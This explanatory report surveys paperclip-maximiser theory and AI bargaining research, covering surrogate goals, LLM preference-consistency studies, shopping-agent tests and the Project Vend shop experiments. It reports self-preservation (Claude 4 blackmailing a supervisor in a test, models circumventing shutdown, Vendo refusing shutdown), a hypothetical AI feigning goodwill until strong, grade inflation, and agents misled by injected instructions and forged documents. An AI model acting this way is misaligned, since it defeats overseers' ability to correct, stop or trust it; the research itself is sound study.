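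Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. Which agent counts as first depends less on clock time than on what each had learned about the other when it committed. Both would benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each can gain by committing first and letting the other adapt. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily but differ slightly on which demands count as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

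Like a blackmailer, a steel supplier who demands payment leaves the machine with fewer paperclips if the machine refuses. A machine that treated every such demand as blackmail would never buy any steel.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource before either can check what the other has done. To avoid a clash, each could promise to withdraw its demand if it proved incompatible with the other's. But each might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so make its own demand unconditional.

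Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem. One objection is that an AI gullible enough to commit in haste would fall for many other arguments for acting before it's too late, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He then argued only that the solution would stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

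### Changing its goal to get more paperclips

A machine normally has reason to refuse a new goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that its current goal can also give it reason to accept a change that makes other agents treat it better. The machine must care how they treat it, and they must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

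Their story begins with a paperclip maximiser that is less intelligent than people:

1. The machine makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more paperclips.
2. When it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but they would know that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires.
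3. Everybody else still has reason to fear it. It changes the weights to one-third each for paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity.
4. It reads that an AI might feign goodwill until it was strong enough to stop pretending, and rewrites its code to make its goals easier to check.
5. To deter blackmailers, it gives itself an enormous penalty for ever giving in, and makes sure that they know.
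6. It becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism for restoring the old goal, and spends considerable computing power looking for one.
7. It expands into space and meets thousands of rivals. Competition forces them all to keep adjusting their goals to influence one another, until the survivors have almost the same utility function. Paperclips now count for only a small part of the machine's.

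The second step is the clearest example of a change that the original goal would favour. Suppose that if the machine keeps its goal, there is a 90% chance that the programmers will switch it off before it makes any paperclips, and a 10% chance that it will make a million. Its expected output is 100,000. If it adopts the mixed goal, they will leave it running and it will make 500,000. If only paperclips count, it should therefore change its goal.

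The machine would do better still if it could pretend to have changed. If people would switch it off only when they caught it, pretending would be the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught was below 50%. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's "first best option" was to deceive people until it was strong enough to turn on them.

A machine therefore has a strong tendency to preserve its goal, but there are exceptions. Omohundro recognised that a machine might adopt a taste for revenge to deter its enemies. The exceptions matter most when other powerful agents can read the machine's goal. Miller and colleagues expect that a machine that quickly became the most powerful agent around would leave its goal unchanged.

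A series of changes could still undermine the original goal. After the second step, the machine judges further changes by the mixed goal, so it might give up paperclips altogether in exchange for something its programmers badly wanted. The original maximiser could try to prevent this by forbidding its later selves from making any change that reduced the number of paperclips, but its programmers would then have less reason to trust it.

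The paper's title suggests that all this contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Miller and colleagues argue that a machine's goal depends partly on its intelligence, because it has to be intelligent enough to see the advantage of changing its goal. But they claim to refute only a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal *in any given environment*. They accept a weaker version, on which almost every combination is possible in some environment. Bostrom's thesis was about which combinations are possible in principle, and the story doesn't refute that. A superintelligent machine could still want only paperclips if it had no rivals to placate, or if it could hide its goal from them.

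### Giving blackmailers something harmless to threaten

The machine could also adopt a *surrogate goal* to limit the damage if a blackmailer carries out a threat. This is an extra goal that an agent takes on so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year.

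Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Suppose the paperclip maximiser comes to dislike such a sphere as much as the loss of 1,000 paperclips. The blackmailer can now threaten to make one. If the machine refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere instead of melting paperclips. The machine therefore loses no paperclips by refusing a threat, where before it lost 200 on average. If it gives in, it still loses 50, because it is meant to respond to the new threat exactly as it would have responded to the old one.

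Baumann sets several conditions:

- The surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's normal activities. It could concern something very rare, or it could take effect only when somebody makes a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he thinks is quite difficult.
- It should be separate from the original goal, so that one act can't harm both. Its importance should also increase without limit with the size of the sphere, so that a blackmailer who wants to raise the stakes will threaten a bigger sphere and not add paperclips to the threat.
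- Blackmailers must believe that the agent really has the new goal. Once it does, it has a reason to keep quiet about it, so it should announce the change beforehand. Designers could also build the surrogate goal in from the start.
- Threatening the agent should be neither easier nor harder than before. If it becomes easier, the agent will attract more threats. If it becomes harder, blackmailers might punish the agent for making the change, and they would aim at its original goal.

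Baumann also suggests a surrogate goal of preventing something that the original goal favours. The maximiser might come to hate green paperclips, but only those that somebody makes in order to carry out a threat. A blackmailer who carried out his threat would then be making paperclips. This version seems particularly brittle to Baumann.

One objection is that the changed machine may not want to keep its surrogate goal. It now cares about preventing spheres, so it would want to stop people from threatening to make them. To do this, it could delete the new goal or add a second surrogate to protect the first. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) considers a similar method for preventing outcomes worse than extinction, and Baumann reports that Yudkowsky rejected it for this reason. Baumann replies that the agent could also be made to value keeping its changed utility function,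 though he admits it isn't clear how.

Baumann himself raised two more problems in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. First, a blackmailer may know that the original threat is easier for him to carry out than the machine realises, which makes it more attractive to him. The machine can offset this by making the surrogate threat easier to carry out, but that weakens its bargaining position. Second, people often infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. A machine that makes paperclips and never does anything about platinum spheres gives them little reason to believe that it cares about spheres. Its designers might solve this by making its goals transparent.

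Once refusal has become harmless, the machine's designers may also be tempted to make it refuse more often. If blackmailers expect this, they may go on threatening paperclips. DiGiovanni argues that it may therefore be important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other decisions about bargaining, so that whoever makes those decisions really cares about the surrogate.

### Trying it with language models

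In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios in which a blackmailer threatened to spend money on hurting the user, for example by spreading rumours about his restaurant. In a second version of each scenario, the blackmailer threatened to burn the same amount of his own money. The models were supposed to give in equally often in both versions.

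Prompts that only explained the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on examples and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, a model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, the models could stop money from burning when nobody was using it as a threat. The three-step method changed how often they did so by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for further training.

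The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It tested only how the target of a threat would respond, not whether a real blackmailer would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues also gave the models just two choices, to give in or refuse. If the restaurant owner could answer the rumours with advertisements, the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be much less clear.

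### Making a clash less costly

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how two agents could apply the idea to the contest over steel. They would agree in advance to play the same game with tokens and then carry out a better version of whatever outcome they reached:

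| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One stands firm, the other backs down | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both back down | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Both stand firm | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |

The agreement replaces each payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5. This preserves the order of the payoffs and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so neither machine should have a reason to play differently. The machines don't have to agree on who would have won, which is useful if both expect to win.

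The better payoffs are possible in this example partly because one machine can also give up the deposit entirely, leaving 8 for its rival and nothing for itself. It would never do so on its own, but under the agreement the rival gives it some of the 8. If both tokens stand firm, a lottery decides whether the machines really fight or both back down.

Agents that could read each other's code might not need tokens. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would but, if they are about to clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting it. He thinks advanced AIs will probably find such methods on their own, but that some may first make hasty commitments that prevent them from using these methods.

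## How consistent and how gullible present AI systems are

Much of the theory about exploiting an AI assumes that the AI ranks every outcome by a single utility function. Nobody writes such a function for a language model, and its preferences, if it has any, come from training. But researchers can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices fit a single ranking.

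### Asking a model what it prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked the models which of two they preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate, for every pair, how likely a model was to choose one outcome over the other.

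Mazeika and colleagues then looked for the utilities that best explained these probabilities. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If the difference between the averages equals the combined noise under the root sign, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

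The fit improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. The largest models also came closer than small ones to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected utility rule requires.

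A model with consistent utilities may not act on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the models' previously measured utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. A paperclip maximiser would do so every time, unless it made a mistake.

Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. This looks like a mild form of goal preservation, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

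The method can't settle whether models have gaps in their preferences, because the model must answer A or B and has no option for "can't compare". Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, but a model that picks each option half the time might be indifferent or might have a gap.

### One noisy ranking or several

A stricter test gave less clear-cut results. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

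Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its answers come from a single ranking, with random noise that affects every item equally, then A is further above C than B is, and the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its preferences aren't circular, because it still picks A over C in most answers, but a single ranking with equal noise can't explain the result.

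In nearly all combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this kind than such noise could produce. When they held the wording and order of the questions fixed, they found these violations in every combination.

They suggest that a model contains a "parliament of thoughts", several rankings that are each consistent in themselves, and that each answer draws on one of them. This would produce inconsistency in the same way as majority voting on a company board. They estimate that the effective number of rankings ranges from one to almost five. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, so some of the differences between rankings reflect confusion about facts rather than values.

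Chawla and colleagues often predicted the answers they had held back more accurately when they assumed several rankings, mostly on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. But several rankings can't fully explain the failures, because in eight of the 28 combinations the answers failed the test even though the estimated number of rankings was one.

These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues assume that noise affects every item equally, while Mazeika and colleagues let it differ between outcomes. When noise differs, answers that come from a single ranking can still fail the stricter test. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and noise variances of 4, 0.01 and 0.01. B beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 69% of the time.

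But uneven noise can't produce true circles of preference, and Chawla and colleagues found some. In one, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Circles may also be easier to find among 50 jokes or 50 road users than among 500 outcomes as varied as a parrot and a change in the law, because more of the choices are close.

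### Sensible choices that depend on the order of the list

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models the simpler task of choosing between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies). Each model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason first. For seven open models, Buchanan and Foster could also read the internal scores that determine the answer.

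All 12 models favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Eleven of them ranked sets of three investments consistently at least 95% of the time, and the other, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so about 86% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk with a utility function:

V = μ − βR

An investment's score is μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. Every model had a positive β, but the largest was nearly four times the smallest. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. With Qwen 3 8B's estimated β of 0.0031, the riskier investment scores 6.6 and the safer one 4.6. With Ministral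 3 8B's β of 0.0114, the riskier one scores −7.9 and the safer one 3.6. A user who delegated this decision would therefore get the riskier investment from Qwen and the safer one from Ministral.

The same models were easily swayed by things that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this effect on a scale where 1 means no change, and Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.12. In a single comparison, that score would mean the odds between the original two options had shifted about fifteenfold.

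Buchanan and Foster say that favouring a position has no economic consequence when the options are identical, because the chooser gets the same thing either way. That is true if choosing is free. Suppose a model values two presses equally but would give up to five paperclips to get whichever is listed first. A trader who always lists his own press first can charge one paperclip for a swap and then another to swap back. The model's ranking of the presses is not circular, and Buchanan and Foster's test for consistent rankings would miss the problem because they averaged over the two listing orders before applying it. The trade works only with goods that the model values almost equally, since a clear difference in value would outweigh the position.

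In the three studies, the models' rankings were mostly consistent, but the strength of their preferences shifted with the question. A money pump needs a preference to reverse, so it would work mainly on close choices. Designers may also be able to choose a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude.

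### When balancing turns into maximising

A model can rank outcomes sensibly in single questions and still behave badly over a long task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would slide into pursuing one quantity without limit, as a paperclip maximiser does, when their instructions called for balance. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks:

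- Harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left.
- Keep one quantity near a target while random changes push it up and down.
- Keep two such quantities near their targets.
- Divide up to ten units per step between two growing totals, each of which brings smaller rewards as it gets larger.

Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, it received the full history of its actions and a separate score for each objective.

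Both models did well with a single target. On the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. The dramatic failures came when a model had two objectives, and they often followed a period of competent work. These are some of the runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose as illustrations:

| Model and task | Runaway began | What the model did | State at step 100 |
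|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 42 | Kept adding to B above its target | B 227 over target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 8 | Kept adding to B, in ever larger amounts from step 31 | B 10,978 over target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 67 | Added 5 to B at almost every step | B 131 over target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two totals | Step 11 | Gave all ten units to A | A 1,076, B 154 |
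| GPT-4o mini, two totals, with a hint to balance them | Step 6 | Gave all ten units to B | A 125, B 1,105 |

Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rate because they wanted to classify the failures rather than rank the models. The table therefore shows which failures can happen but not how often they do.

The failures greatly reduced the scores the models could see. At step 99 of its worst run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units to B. It earned 325 points for consuming them and lost about 110,000 for being so far over the target. On its last step, Claude 3.5 Haiku earned about 0.9 points by adding ten units to A, when adding them to B would have earned about 6.3. It also received a penalty of 460 for the imbalance.

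Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations, none of which they tested:

- The model copies the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation.
- When it is unsure, it falls back on the assumption that more is always better.
- Its training may have added different goals into one total, and an agent that maximises a simple sum can often do well by pursuing one goal and neglecting the other.
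- A long, repetitive task gradually pushes its internal state towards erratic behaviour.

The first explanation fits the worst run best. From step 31, GPT-4o mini added 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units, as a system trained to continue text might continue a list of numbers. An agent that wanted only the points for consumption would have asked for an enormous amount at the first step, since nothing in the task limited it. GPT-4o mini instead spent the early steps keeping both quantities near their targets. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the behaviour "runaway-optimiser-like", and its results do resemble a runaway optimiser's. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, however, these models did badly at the only objectives they had been given.

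### Buying from strangers

Agents that trade with people or with other agents have lost money mostly by believing false claims, giving in to persuasion or settling too quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. Getting all of them was worth twice the average price, and anything less was worth nothing. The shopping agent had to maximise that value minus the price it paid.

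The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the market showed them the three best matches. Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put misleading material in their descriptions, including false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals and text disguised as instructions to the shopping agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, though Gemini had some trouble with the more forceful false instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable. When given false instructions, they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented reviews, tricks that people have long used on one another.

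Agents that resisted lies still shopped carelessly. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always took the first offer in some conditions. Suppose a meal is worth $24 to a customer, and the first restaurant to reply offers it for $15 and a second offers it for $10 a moment later. An agent that accepts at once gains its customer $9 instead of $14. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant could profit more by replying faster than by improving its meals.

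When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that some models chose worse businesses to contact and then accepted an early, poor offer.

A consistent ranking does not help an agent that never compares offers. The paperclip maximiser would wait for a second offer whenever it expected waiting to produce more paperclips.

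### An AI that ran a shop

In a less controlled test in 2025, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Its customers were Anthropic staff, who soon began testing what they could get out of it.

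Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into giving them discount codes and then into applying those codes to prices it had already quoted. It gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers were eligible for its 25% staff discount, Claudius said this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits when nobody was trying to exploit it. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

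In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools for checking costs and tracking customers. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items.

The chief executive may have contributed little to the improvement. It approved Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic made one of the most useful changes simply by requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

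The new version was still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee told Claudius that everyone in their part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius believed this without evidence, then announced that a staff member named Mihir had become the real chief executive.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further when Anthropic let them test both versions. In an article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern describes how nearly 70 colleagues tested the first version. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

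The second version resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long record of conversations had made it harder for the agent to keep track of its goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

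It is harder to say whether the shop's losses were bad by the agent's own standard. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training models to be helpful, so they made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If training had given Claudius the goal of pleasing whoever was talking to it, giving away a tungsten cube served that goal, and only its owners lost. The forged minutes are a clearer trap, because an agent would have been worse off for believing them whether it wanted to make a profit or to obey its real managers.

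None of these losses required circular preferences. The reporters could attack the shop however they liked, and they chose lies and persistence, which work without any knowledge of how the agent ranks its options. The agents may still have been vulnerable to money pumps, since a tester who can get everything for free has no reason to build one. But the shop would have saved a lot of money if the agents had checked whether a board meeting had taken place, and very little if their preferences had been more consistent.

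Agents have since become harder to deceive in this way. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a test in which about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One editor sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and called the request official, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused a request to shut itself down and hand control to a person, which could reflect a tendency to preserve itself or just the same caution about unauthorised requests.

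Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs and has an interest in its success, said the vending machine at Anthropic now does so well that he doubts people could do much better. Vendo's trouble came from honest customers. When dozens of their requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

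## Whether real agents resemble the paperclip maximiser

An agent that loses track of its own orders is very different from a machine that ranks every action by how many paperclips it will produce. Agents might come to resemble the paperclip maximiser as AI improves, but some critics think that even a very capable AI never would. If they are right, real agents may lack the maximiser's reasons for avoiding traps.

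### Whether intelligence brings better goals

A common first reaction to the thought experiment is that a truly intelligent machine would notice how pointless paperclips are. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned this reaction into an argument about the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the usual case for thinking that AI threatens human survival from two premises:

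1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They accept both premises but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first is about general intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence should be able to do the same. The second premise would then be false of the machine described in the first.

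Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would make an AI dangerous, because a chess program that only searches for good moves has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. An adult takes a similar step when she lets a child win because the point of the game is to have fun. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that killing everyone would help it win. They argue that "the line seems to be arbitrary" if the program can work this out but cannot work out that killing everyone would be bad.

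In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would not accept both. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the program will correctly judge that killing everyone isn't bad. If "bad" means that it reduces the world's happiness, the program can agree and carry on, because happiness isn't part of its goal.

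This seems to answer the charge of arbitrariness. The program thinks about its off switch because the switch affects whether it wins. It may think about ethics for the same reason, perhaps to predict what its opponents will do. It doesn't need a new goal to think about either.

Häggström expects a superintelligent machine to reflect on its final goal at least sometimes, but to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. The machine might still change its goal under pressure. For example, a more powerful AI that wanted to preserve ecosystems might threaten to destroy every paperclip it came across, but promise a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopted the same goal. The machine would accept without having found anything wrong with its goal of making paperclips.

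The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't overcome its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what the critics deny.

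He thinks the critics are right only if three disputed claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them would move any such agent to act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. Even if the critics are right, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have strong reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

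Philosophers disagree about the third claim. Kant thought that greater rationality brings stronger moral motivation, while Hume thought that no belief can move anyone to act without a desire. Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs motivate some agents, the thesis requires only that there could be other agents whom those beliefs don't motivate.

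Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, avoids the dispute about moral truth by asking what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to believe. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal, except goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals about its own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. Someone who thinks that no intelligent machine could want only paperclips must then believe that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one, and that people who badly wanted paperclips could not organise themselves to make paperclips efficiently.

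His best argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen. Suppose engineers connect one to a simpler machine built to maximise paperclips. The simpler machine lists its options, uses the oracle to predict how many paperclips each would lead to, and picks the option with the highest number. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, even though neither part is one alone. Anyone who denies that this is possible would have to claim that nobody could build an accurate oracle, or that it would stop working once somebody used it for paperclips.

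Müller and Cannon could say that this combination lacks general intelligence because it never questions its goal. It would still plan better than any person, and it would be rational in the sense used in this report. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. So neither their argument nor Petersen's hope that vague goals would lead a machine to ethics rules out a paperclip maximiser.

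### Agents with many goals

People don't pursue one goal at the expense of everything else, and Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no intelligent agent could. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, and fear makes it run from a cracking twig. These mechanisms often conflict, and the situation determines which one prevails. Heylighen considers this inconsistency an advantage, because when one mechanism favours an extreme course of action, others counteract it.

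He thinks a single-minded machine would be overwhelmed by the number of things it had to consider. A chess game offers about 30 moves at each of about 60 turns, so the number of possible games is roughly

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. A machine that tried to list every obstacle to making paperclips would have to include hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and would never finish. Heylighen concludes that an agent needs a rich set of values to tell it what to ignore.

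Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because programs such as AlphaZero play far better than people without examining 10⁸⁸ games. AlphaZero learned which moves to ignore by pursuing the single goal of winning. Heylighen points out that such shortcuts tend to work only for one type of problem, but an AI could learn from human writing what usually matters in the world and then use that knowledge for any purpose. The number of possibilities does rule out a perfect maximiser, but Arbital's definition doesn't require one.

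Heylighen has a stronger case about language models. They learn facts and values from the same texts, so he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would look into machinery and materials. He puts the chance that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

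That is probably a good prediction about an ordinary conversation, but models have done worse things in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Plenty of human writing contains blackmail, so a model that learns from it can learn to blackmail.

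Heylighen also argues that AI has no drive to survive, because it did not evolve by competing for resources. The theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive, since an agent may resist shutdown just to finish its task. In a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models were working through a list of mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and continued to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. The resistance therefore looks more like confusion about the instructions than a drive to survive, though a machine that resisted shutdown because it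 was confused would still be hard to stop.

Having several goals also changes what an agent has reason to do, because an action can serve one goal without serving the whole set. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

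Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 and counts each injured person as a loss of 100,000. It could seize a steelworks, which would bring 2 million extra paperclips but injure 50 people:

2,000,000 − 50 × 100,000 = −3,000,000

The machine leaves the steelworks alone, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser would seize it. But if the steelworks would bring 10 million paperclips, the same calculation gives a gain of 5 million, and the machine seizes it too. Thorstad calls an extreme version of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm of permanently taking control away from humanity. He thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect training to produce such agents.

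The example shows that a second goal gives limited protection if the first has no upper limit. The second goal also has to keep influencing the agent's behaviour. In the *BioBlue* experiments, small models instructed to balance two objectives sometimes ended up pursuing only one.

An agent with many goals can still be consistent, in which case it maximises a utility function that includes all of them. It would refuse a change of goal or a counterfeit for reasons similar to the maximiser's. But a stranger would have more ways to influence it. He could offer or threaten anything it values, and if the situation determines which value takes priority, he could try to create a situation that suits him.

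### What training puts into an agent

A machine that wants reward would forge it as soon as it could. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training doesn't normally produce such a machine. Reward is a signal that strengthens whatever processes in the system came before it. An agent need not want the signal or even know it exists.

In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that it could press the button itself, but it has no reason to do so unless training has also made it care about the button.

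The agents that overused the button for resetting their needs fit this account, because they were not good at seeking reward. The language models that inflated their own grades are a harder case, because Turner's argument is less reassuring when a system can find the shortcut by chance before training ends.

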